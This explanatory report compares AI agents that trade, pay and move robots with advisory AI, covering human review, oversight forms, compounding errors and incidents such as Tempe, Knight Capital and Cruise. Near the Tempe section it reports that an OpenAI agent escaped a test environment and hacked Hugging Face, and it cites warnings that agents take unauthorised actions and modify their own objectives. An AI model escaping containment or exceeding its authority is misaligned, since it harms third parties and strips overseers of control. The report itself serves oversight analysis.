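# AI agents that act in finance and robotics: their risks, and how their safety assurance differs from that of advisory AI

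## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through tools or a machine, with limited human involvement. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines agentic AI in nearly the same terms in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In finance and robotics, agents sell shares, pay merchants, steer vehicles and move robot arms. An *advisory system* is an AI system whose output, such as a forecast or a recommendation, has no effect until a person acts on it. Examples are a chatbot that suggests selling a stock and a screen that shows a forklift driver the shortest way to a shelf.

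The same model can advise or act. To act, it needs *execution authority*, the technical and legal power to make an action take effect. The technical power might come from an access token for a brokerage account or a connection to a motor controller, and the legal power from a customer's authorisation or an operating permit. An agent can have the power to act while a person keeps the legal responsibility. At Robinhood, an American retail broker, an agent can sell a customer's stock without asking first, but the customer remains liable for every trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

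When software can act on its own answers, a wrong answer leads to a wrong trade or a misdirected machine, so safety evidence that was sufficient for advice may no longer be enough.

### One decision, two paths

Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, gives a sample instruction for AI connected to a client's account: each morning, trim any position above 10% of the portfolio back to 8%. Two of the broker's products could handle this rule. With AI Integration, the assistant drafts the order and the client reviews and submits it. With Autonomous Trading, which the broker announced on October 21, 2026, the assistant submits the order itself.

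A warehouse pallet truck is a comparable case in robotics. A planner can show an operator a route to drive, or the truck can drive the route on its own.

| Step | Trimming a holding | Moving a pallet | If the system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sense | Read positions and prices | Read cameras, laser scanner and map | Unchanged |
| 2. Interpret | Compare each holding with the 10% limit | Locate the truck, the shelf and any obstacles | Unchanged |
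| 3. Plan | Draft a sell order | Compute a route | Unchanged |
| 4. Review | The client reads the draft | The operator looks at the route | Disappears |
| 5. Commit | The client submits the order | The operator starts driving | Passes to the software |
| 6. Carry out | The broker checks the order and sends it to market | Motors and brakes move the truck | Continues without the client or operator |
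| 7. Effect | Shares leave the account and cash arrives | The pallet reaches the shelf | Unchanged if all goes well |

An example shows what step 4 was doing. Suppose the portfolio is worth $100,000, all of it in shares, and one holding has grown to $12,000. If "portfolio" includes the cash from the sale, selling $4,000 of the holding reduces it to 8%. If "portfolio" means shares only, the total shrinks with the sale, and the right amount x solves (12,000 − x) / (100,000 − x) = 0.08, which gives about $4,348. The instruction can be read either way. A client who reviews the draft can correct the amount before the trade, while a client on the autonomous path is notified afterward. The difference here is only about $348, but the rule runs every morning on every position.

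The client on the autonomous path still made a decision, but she made it earlier and in general terms, before seeing any of the mornings on which the rule would run. She also lost the chance to bring in facts the software can't access, such as her employer's ban on staff selling its stock this month.

An operator who follows a displayed route keeps looking the whole way. He slows down for a wet patch, waits for a colleague to cross, and ignores the route if someone has left a ladder in the aisle. Because he reviews the route as he drives, a truck that drives itself has to replace many small corrections, whereas the trading agent replaces a single review and click.

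### Hazard, assurance, and two kinds of checking

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to physical or financial harm. When an AI system is driving a truck, a bad route is already a hazard, whereas a bad route shown on a screen can't hurt anyone unless a driver follows it.

Some errors barely matter until a system can act. The Financial Stability Board describes an institution that pairs an agent with a large language model to decide on its steps. Because the model's output is probabilistic, the agent might duplicate tasks or perform them in the wrong order. Repeated advice is merely redundant, but an agent that repeats a sale sells twice as much as the client wanted. In the example, the institution keeps the agent away from all financial transactions until it has run further tests, including deliberate attempts to prompt the agent to exceed its limits.

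*Assurance* is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers gain it through *verification*, which is checking whether the system meets its specification, and *validation*, which is checking whether it is fit for its real use.

For the trimming rule, a test team could run ten thousand made-up portfolios and confirm that every position above 10% was cut to exactly 8%. That would verify the software but not validate the rule, which may be wrong for a client who pays tax on each sale, or on a morning when one stock passes 10% only because everything else has crashed. Similarly, a pallet truck can stop short of every obstacle on the test track and still be unfit for a warehouse full of shrink-wrapped loads that its laser scanner detects poorly.

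An organisation that only takes advice from an AI system can validate it less thoroughly, because the person at step 4 does some of the validation for each piece of advice. That check is imperfect, since people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. Without that person, someone has to do that validation in advance, for situations nobody has seen yet.

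### Cases near the boundary

Asking what happens if the person does nothing is a more reliable way to tell whether a system acts or advises than going by its product name.

When Interactive Brokers opened client accounts to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, each trade instruction appeared in a separate tab as a pre-filled order that the client could approve with one click. Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* explained that nothing reached the market without that approval. This makes the system advisory, though calling it that slightly overstates the client's role. The assistant may already have chosen the stock, size and price, and a client who clicks through forty drafts a day contributes little judgment.

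A conventional robo-adviser asks the customer some questions, allocates their money among funds, and automatically rebalances the allocation from time to time. It trades even if the customer does nothing, so it has execution authority despite its name. But it has very little latitude in how it uses that authority, so it isn't much of an agent. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) contrasts this with an agent instructed to cut exposure if volatility rises dramatically. That agent has to work out what "dramatically" means and how much to sell.

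An AI product can also act without giving advice. ChelseaAI, from the broker ThinkMarkets, lets an AI assistant place, change and close orders on a trader's instruction. The vendor's text in Khaleej Times' *ThinkMarkets launches ChelseaAI, bringing live CFD trading into AI assistants* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an adviser". By that description, it offers no recommendations.

**Driver assistance that steers while a person supervises.** A lane-departure warning that beeps is advisory. A system that turns the wheel to hold the lane is acting, even with an attentive driver, because the car turns unless the driver overrides it. Safety engineers would call this driver *on the loop*, watching and able to intervene, and the client who approves each order *in the loop*. The law may still hold the driver responsible, which would separate liability from technical power, as at Robinhood.

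An alert that freezes an account unless someone objects gives the software authority to act, subject to a veto. It may work like advice on a weekday afternoon, when analysts are at their desks, but at three in the morning the account freezes because no one is there to object. Anyone assessing the software's safety should therefore treat the freeze as the system's own action.

A large international bank described by the Financial Stability Board uses the opposite default, in which a new fraud detection rule takes effect only if the bank's fraud analysts approve it. Its fraud agent monitors activity continuously and proposes new rules. The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, so an advisory system can still have a great deal of influence.

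These cases suggest that autonomy depends on the action and the deployment, not on the model alone. The same Claude model can draft an order in one part of an Interactive Brokers account and submit one in another. Connect Trade (2026), which links software to more than 20 brokers, lets its clients configure agents either to trade automatically or to wait for manual approval of each order. Authority can differ between actions even within one account. With full access, an assistant using ChelseaAI can close a position but can never withdraw money. A safety test of a model by itself therefore cannot establish that a brokerage or warehouse deployment is safe, because the test leaves out what the deployment allows the model to do.

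The Financial Stability Board warns that agents can take unauthorised actions and can set or modify their own objectives as they interact with their surroundings. A permission setting determines what an agent may do, but a more capable model may make that setting harder to enforce.

### Where deployment stands in late 2026

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) provides the broadest figures for finance. Of the 352 financial firms it surveyed, 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI, including 29% that were still piloting it and 23% that had gone further. Adoption was higher among financial technology firms (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

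These numbers probably overstate how much authority firms have given AI agents. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. "Adoption" also includes agents that don't handle customers' money. Reuters (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions as current uses. However, the survey closed in January 2026, before the year's main product launches.

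In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that professional trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Financial Stability Board likewise found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading. Algorithmic and high-frequency trading programs have long had the authority to execute trades, but giving it to general-purpose models that interpret instructions in ordinary language would be new.

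Retail brokers have moved faster on that point. Robinhood launched its service in May 2026. Customers can connect an agent from any platform to a separate account with its own funds, receive an alert for each trade and pause trading at any time, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). The beta covers stocks only. In one example from Robinhood (2026), an agent builds a portfolio around a theme such as semiconductors, watches for new entrants and rebalances at regular intervals. Robinhood has some 27 million funded customers, which is the potential audience for the service, not the number who have turned on an agent.

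Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, followed in June with a service that lets assistants trade and pay within limits the user sets. On August 25 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to live brokerage accounts. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reported that a few prompts are enough to make trades or set up a savings plan. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, which covered the launch, described Interactive Brokers as still keeping its AI advisory-only, but the broker added the autonomous mode within two months.

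In that mode, the agent trades only in a separate partition with cash the client has allocated to it, and only individual, non-margin accounts are eligible. Clients qualify by either passing a 12-question knowledge check or executing at least ten trades over two weeks with manual approval, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. Ten manually approved trades are little evidence of how an agent will behave in a falling market. Charles Schwab has been more conservative. Its pilot, outlined on October 15, connects traders' AI to its systems but bars the model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*.

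Agents have been slower to take over transactions in payments than in retail trading. Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly to recommend purchases, which people then made themselves, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that step too. Robinhood had already given some customers a virtual credit card that an agent can use, within spending limits, to book a flight or a restaurant table.

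Robots have had execution authority for much longer. A welding arm on a car assembly line moves without anyone approving each weld. Most such arms repeat a programmed path inside a fenced area, so, like the robo-adviser, they have full authority over the movement but hardly any latitude in choosing it. Counting factory robots is therefore a poor way to estimate how many AI agents factories use. Driverless taxis have both authority and latitude. They carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic in several American and Chinese cities, and software chooses each manoeuvre. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage, mostly in factory and warehouse pilots with staff close by.

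Some newer robots run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. A VLA can merge the interpreting, planning and committing steps in the table above, so even if someone restored the review step, the operator might have no drafted plan to read.

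## Human review as a safety barrier

If an AI agent is more dangerous than an advisory system because nobody reviews its actions, the obvious remedy is to have a person review them. A bank could let an agent prepare payments and have an employee approve each one. On this view, a supervised agent is as safe as an advisory system, because in both cases a person must approve an action before it happens.

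The argument has five premises about the reviewer:

1. She sees the facts that bear on the action.
2. She has time to consider them.
3. She can tell a good action from a bad one.
4. She is willing to refuse.
5. Her refusal can still prevent the effect.

The premises don't have to hold perfectly. People who take advice from software are fallible too, so an agent's reviewer only has to be as good a check as the user of an advisory system. The argument is plainly right in the simplest case, where an Interactive Brokers client approves each pre-filled order, because that client is using an advisory system. The argument becomes weaker when a firm uses an agent to do far more work with far less attention from staff, which is what agents are good at.

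Small weaknesses in each premise also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises holds for 95% of bad actions and that the failures are independent. The reviewer then stops 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of them. If the failures instead cluster on the same busy mornings, the overall figure rises towards 95%, but all the missed bad actions occur on those mornings.

### Reviewing 100,000 actions a day

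If an advisory system handles N cases a day with an error rate e, and the people who use it catch a fraction c of the errors, then N × e × (1 − c) errors take effect each day. With invented figures of 100 cases a day, a 2% error rate and a 70% catch rate, that is 100 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6 errors a day.

An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day at the same 2% error rate makes 2,000 errors a day. To let through no more than 0.6 errors a day, its reviewers must catch 99.97% of them (1 − 0.6/2,000), whereas the adviser's users catch 70%.

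| Invented case | Actions a day | Errors made | Share caught | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 100 | 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| Agent, with reviewers as good as the adviser's users | 100,000 | 2,000 | 70% | 600 |
| Agent that does no worse than the adviser | 100,000 | 2,000 | 99.97% | 0.6 |

When an agent takes over work that people would have done anyway, such as card payments, a defender of human review could fairly object that this comparison should use error rates instead of totals. Six hundred errors in 100,000 actions is the same rate as 0.6 in 100, and a bank that does a thousand times the business expects more mistakes. The objection is weaker when the agent creates the extra volume, for instance by rebalancing a portfolio every hour instead of every year, because the losses from all those errors come out of one customer's savings, which don't grow with the number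 of trades.

Both comparisons also assume that reviewers still catch 70% at the higher volume. At three minutes per case, one person can check the adviser's 100 cases in five hours. Checking 100,000 would take 5,000 hours, the equivalent of 625 people each working an eight-hour shift.

### Facts and time

The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. A reviewer who sees only the final step can miss the error. For example, an agent might take a supplier's new bank details from a fraudster's email and, eleven steps later, draft a $40,000 payment to that account. The reviewer approves the payment because the supplier's name and the amount match the invoice.

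Showing the reviewer more facts leaves her less time to consider them. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms record an agent's reasoning at each autonomous decision point, the tools and data it accessed, and how it interpreted success. Such a record would probably have exposed the email if the reviewer had read that far, but at five seconds a step, a record of 300 steps takes 25 minutes to read.

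The usual solution is to review fewer actions. Breeden thought it was probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. When the Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on October 15, 2026, it said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

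Suppose triggers flag 5,000 of the invented agent's 100,000 daily actions, and those 5,000 include 90% of the errors, or 1,800. Reviewers who catch 70% of these stop 1,260 and miss 540. Another 200 errors are never flagged, so 740 take effect. That is only somewhat worse than the 600 under full review, and it takes a twentieth of the labour. But even perfect reviewers would miss the 200 unflagged errors, and the triggers would have to flag at least 99.97% of errors to match the adviser. Safety now depends mostly on the triggers rather than the reviewers. This is an improvement in one respect, since engineers can test a trigger on a million cases and can't do that with a person.

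A firm can also have people review rules instead of individual actions. At the bank with the fraud agent, analysts review each new detection rule, since no team could review the more than 80 million signals the system monitors each day. The system helped cut the bank's fraud losses by more than a fifth year on year in the first half of its 2026 financial year, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

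This is probably the best answer to the problem of time, but it depends on fraud rules staying the same once approved. Analysts can run a fixed rule on last month's transactions and see which payments it would have blocked. An instruction such as "cut exposure if volatility rises dramatically" can't be checked as completely, because the agent interprets the words anew each time.

Full review also remains workable where something outside the system limits the volume. The Financial Stability Board describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Staff used to take one to three days to draft each assessment. AI now does it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the drafts, roughly 190 per working day. The software could write thousands more, but the number of requests depends on the people selling the policies.

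### Telling a good action from a bad one

The classic discussion of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about industrial plants. It describes how automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. Bainbridge observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators the situations they could not work out how to automate.

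People who monitor automated systems also get out of practice at running them. Bainbridge, in passages quoted in Inner Airmanship's *isnt it ironic dont you think* (2018), explained that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet when operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and they need more skill than usual. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who were about to take manual control would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

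The same problems can arise in a bank. A credit officer who has spent three years approving machine-drafted decisions hasn't worked through a borrower's accounts from scratch in that time, and a colleague who joined last year may never have done so. A payments reviewer who gets one flagged transaction without context doesn't have half an hour to find out what the agent has been doing all morning.

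Bainbridge was writing about control rooms, and approving a loan doesn't require the fine timing needed to steady a chemical process. A language model can also explain its proposal in words, which a valve controller of the 1980s could not, but this helps only if the explanation exposes errors rather than making them sound reasonable. Still, Strauch, a former employee of America's transport accident investigator, found in *Ironies of Automation* (2017) that the issues Bainbridge raised remained unresolved despite decades of research and many accident investigations.

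Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead even a reviewer who has kept her skills to make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts a bad proposal. For example, a client might approve the sale of the wrong stock because the assistant drafted the order. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If no draft order appears, a client might not notice that one holding has doubled in size.

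Approval screens give no protection against errors of omission. They let a person refuse what an agent proposes, but they don't show what it should have proposed. In robotics, an omission alone can cause an accident, as when a vehicle doesn't brake.

The Financial Stability Board lists some beliefs that weaken oversight: that AI always behaves predictably in the same environment, that its output is nearly always correct, that the environment will stay predictable, and that having a human involved ensures effective oversight. To counter automation bias, it suggests that systems give confidence scores or ask for human feedback in specific situations. Confidence scores direct the reviewer to doubtful cases, but they don't flag errors that receive a high score.

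Supervisors know roughly what mistakes junior staff make, but they have less basis for predicting an agent's mistakes. What they learn about an agent may also go out of date when the vendor changes the underlying model. The Financial Stability Board's June draft advised firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance dropped the idea and warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, CNA reported.

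*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to treat human variability as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. A bank clerk who notices that an elderly customer is taking instructions over the phone may stop a fraud that no rule describes. Removing people from a process because they catch only 70% of the known errors would also lose catches like this one. But the same variability makes it hard to estimate reliably how much a reviewer will catch, and the argument for supervised agents depends on that estimate.

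### Being willing to refuse

A reviewer can approve an action with one click, but refusing it may mean making a phone call, writing an explanation and delaying a customer. The Financial Stability Board therefore says that oversight is meaningful only if the people doing it have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests using performance metrics that reward the quality of oversight decisions, and assigning staff who didn't build a deployed system to monitor it.

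It also describes two patterns that firms should investigate. In the first, called *rubber-stamping*, reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. In the second, reviewers override the agent in ways that suggest it is pervasively misaligned with what the firm wants.

Rubber-stamping is hard to recognise from a single day's record. In the invented adviser example, a careful user who never rejects a correct case turns down an average of 1.4 cases in 100. By chance, she will approve all 100 on about one day in four (0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24). Over a month, her record will still look different from that of a colleague who approves every case without reading it.

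If the system improves until it errs once in 10,000 actions, a reviewer who checks 160 a day will see a bad action about once every three months. If she catches 70% of them, she will refuse about three actions a year. A colleague who approves everything without reading it will refuse none, and their manager can hardly tell the two apart from their approval rates. The reviewer may also reasonably assume that the next action is fine before looking at it, since she will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000.

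Firms can plant errors to keep reviewers alert and measure their catch rate directly. Airport security managers do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors work less well for failures nobody has imagined, because someone has to think of an error to plant it.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how several of the premises can fail at once. On the evening of March 18, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. She had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

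The operator spent 34% of her time in the car looking at her phone, and last glanced at it six seconds before the crash, SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. According to the NTSB, vehicle data show that she began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 105 metres in six seconds and about 35 centimetres in 0.02 seconds.

The software hadn't properly identified the woman as a pedestrian. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had deactivated it for testing. In simulations by Volvo, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 tests, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Uber had also prevented its own system from braking immediately in an emergency, relying instead on the operator. It had in effect replaced an automatic barrier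 with a human one, assuming that the operator would be watching.

Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The website Visual Expert objects that the report blames the operator despite all the evidence about the company. The objection has some force for anyone designing such a system, because a company that blames the operator may just hire better operators, when the lesson of the contributing factors is that a pedestrian's life should not depend on an operator.

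A defender of human oversight would be partly right to blame the Tempe crash on poor supervision of operators rather than on a limit to what operators can do. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and monitored its operators ineffectively. If someone had regularly reviewed how they behaved behind the wheel, this operator might have put her phone away.

The operator was only 19 minutes into her drive, so the crash is little evidence of how long people can stay attentive. But Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (Colyer, 2020) applied that passage to self-driving cars. Better supervision might have prevented this crash, but it wouldn't have made people reliable at watching for a whole shift.

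The operator in Tempe also had no proposed action to reject. The car kept going, so she had to notice the pedestrian herself and work out that the software wasn't going to respond.

In finance, too, a refusal can come too late. A client on a broker's autonomous path learns of a trade after it has happened, and the Financial Stability Board warns that an agent's unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible to override or remedy. Even when approval is required in advance, a refusal only works if the agent has no other way to act. Policymakers have become more worried about this since July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An agent can also become able to do more after a firm has designed its approval step. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Board's final report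 noted that agents' capabilities can change if they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

### Six forms of oversight

Having a person approve every action is one way to oversee an AI system. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes six common forms of oversight, which differ mainly in when a person gets involved.

| Form | What people do | When they can intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
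| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Before each effect | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors performance | When the monitor raises an alert | Staff handle automated alerts |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | During operation | A chatbot hands over a frustrated customer |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its guardrails | Mostly before operation | Managers set limits for an agent |
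| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | After someone notices trouble | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and provide redress | After the effect | A customer appeals a refused loan |

The argument that a supervised agent is as safe as an adviser applies only when there is a human in the loop. The Financial Stability Board considers this form of oversight suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it points to a human in command, who makes a few general decisions instead of thousands of specific ones. This person can have plenty of time and information, but has to anticipate the agent's mistakes instead of recognising them.

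AI in the loop addresses the problem of volume because boredom doesn't affect a monitoring model. The Asian Banker reported that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which they call "AI as a judge". However, the monitor also needs assurance, and it may miss the same errors as the agent if the two are similar. Financial institutions and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

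Contestability works better in finance than in robotics. A bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal and compensate the applicant, although some harm may remain if she has lost the house she wanted to buy. Someone injured by a robot can also appeal, but the appeal can't undo the injury.

Firms can combine these forms and switch between them. An agent might run with a human on the loop until its performance falls below a threshold, and then need approval for each action. Reviewers would then suddenly have much more work just when the agent is least reliable, so a firm that plans to switch this way should check that it has enough trained staff, or let the agent stop and wait.

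### Testing with and without the person

An advisory system should be tested together with its user. A test team could recruit the analysts who will use it, give them a normal day's workload with some wrong advice mixed in, and measure how often they make bad decisions. A result of, say, 0.6 bad decisions per 100 cases would describe the analysts and the software together, so the team would need to repeat the test if the firm doubled the workload, redesigned the screen or hired less experienced analysts.

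For an acting system, it is safer to start by assuming that human reviewers catch no errors. The invented agent must then let through no more than 0.6 errors per 100,000 actions without human help, or about one in 167,000. Engineers can count automatic limits outside the model towards this target, provided they have tested those limits too.

Assuming that reviewers catch nothing is deliberately pessimistic, and it could keep a useful system out of service. A team can reasonably relax this assumption in two situations. In the first, every action waits for approval and reviewers can handle the volume. The system is then advisory, so the team can use a measured catch rate. In the second, the system stops safely before it asks for help. If a warehouse robot halts in front of an unfamiliar object and waits for an operator, a slow or distracted operator delays work but doesn't put anyone in the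 robot's path.

Uber's test car met neither condition. It kept moving unless the operator intervened, so its engineers would have had to show that it was safe while she was looking at her phone. They probably could not have done so with emergency braking disabled.

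## Speed, reversibility and safe stopping

A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait for help safely, but a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway can cause a crash within seconds. So the harm from an error depends on the situation in which the system acts, as well as on how often it errs. Four properties matter most:

1. Time to harm against time to intervene: how quickly the harm arrives, compared with how long someone needs to notice the error, decide what to do and stop it.
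2. Reversibility: whether anyone can restore the earlier situation, and at what cost.
3. Accumulation: whether errors add up, or cause further errors, over the steps of a task.
4. Whether there is a *safe state*, a condition the system can enter on failure in which harm does not continue or grow.

An advisory system usually does well on all four without any effort from its designers. For instance, a chatbot that goes silent is normally harmless. With an acting system, even a simple error can continue for hours. If an agent sells the wrong stock at 9:31 and the client reads the alert at noon, her time to intervene is about two and a half hours, even if she acts as soon as she reads it.

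### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will complete a 100-step task without an error about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), but a 1,000-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete the 100-step task without an error 99% of the time, it would have to average no more than about one error per 10,000 steps.

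These figures don't measure how badly the failed tasks go, which depends on what happens after the first error. This matters especially in *imitation learning*, the method by which many robots learn to copy an expert's demonstrations. During training, every camera image comes from a run that the expert controlled, but in use the robot's own movements determine what it sees next. If its gripper drifts two centimetres to the left, the next image may be unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another error more likely.

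Standard machine-learning theory assumes that a system's inputs in use come from the same distribution as its training data. This assumption can fail when a system that learns by imitating an expert influences its own inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in this case, the bound on how much worse the system does than the expert grows with the square of the task length.

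*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally how one error can ruin the rest of a task. Suppose a learner has probability ε of going wrong at each step and never recovers once it does. In a task of H steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins the remaining H − t + 1 steps. When εH is small, the expected loss is roughly εH²/2. At 99.9% reliability per step, the learner loses an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A learner that recovered immediately from each error would lose an average of only 0.1 and 0.2 steps, respectively.

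Quadratic growth in errors is a worst case. On tasks where mistakes are easier to recover from, an expert who corrects the learner's own mistakes during training can bring the growth closer to linear. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as with the angles of a robot's joints, errors can compound exponentially with task length, even if the learner imitates the expert well on the expert's own data. Longer demonstrations don't prevent this.

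Acting on its own results helps a system when each step shrinks the previous error, and harms it when each step enlarges that error. If a gripper starts one centimetre off and each step multiplies the error by 1.1, it will be more than a metre off after 50 steps. If the robot instead looks again and corrects its aim, halving the error at each step, less than a millimetre will remain after four steps.

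The same is true of the trimming rule. An agent that rereads the account before each order will find the holding already at 8% and won't sell again, but one that relies on its notes from earlier that morning might sell twice. In 2012, an American broker's trading software kept sending orders that had already been filled because it had lost this kind of check.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to trading venues. The fullest official account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

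The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg.

Seven years later, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, those seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had the count that would have stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

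The router sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. They resulted in 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of short positions, which lose money when prices rise. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the volume.

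Starting at about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the open, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

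The SEC listed several missing controls:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance for staff on responding to such an incident.
- The account where the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.
- The main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and lagged when volume was high.

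If the positions grew at an even pace, the account passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Even if someone had stopped the router after one minute, which would be an excellent response time for a human, the account would have held positions of nearly $150 million. Faster staff would have reduced the loss, but only an automatic control could have kept the account near its limit.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly generated live quotes from test data. It changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control their access to the market.

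### The Cruise crash, October 2, 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds for the investigation report that Cruise (2024) released. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's timings with those in the rest of the report.

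| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
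| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The second movement was a deliberate safety feature. Cruise's cars would stay where they were after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others. The software chose between these responses by using its tracking data to estimate where the object had struck the car. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was visible to the relevant laser sensors, and the software wrongly recorded a side collision, which led the car to pull over.

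A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 units of its driving software and stated that an updated version would have kept the car stationary.

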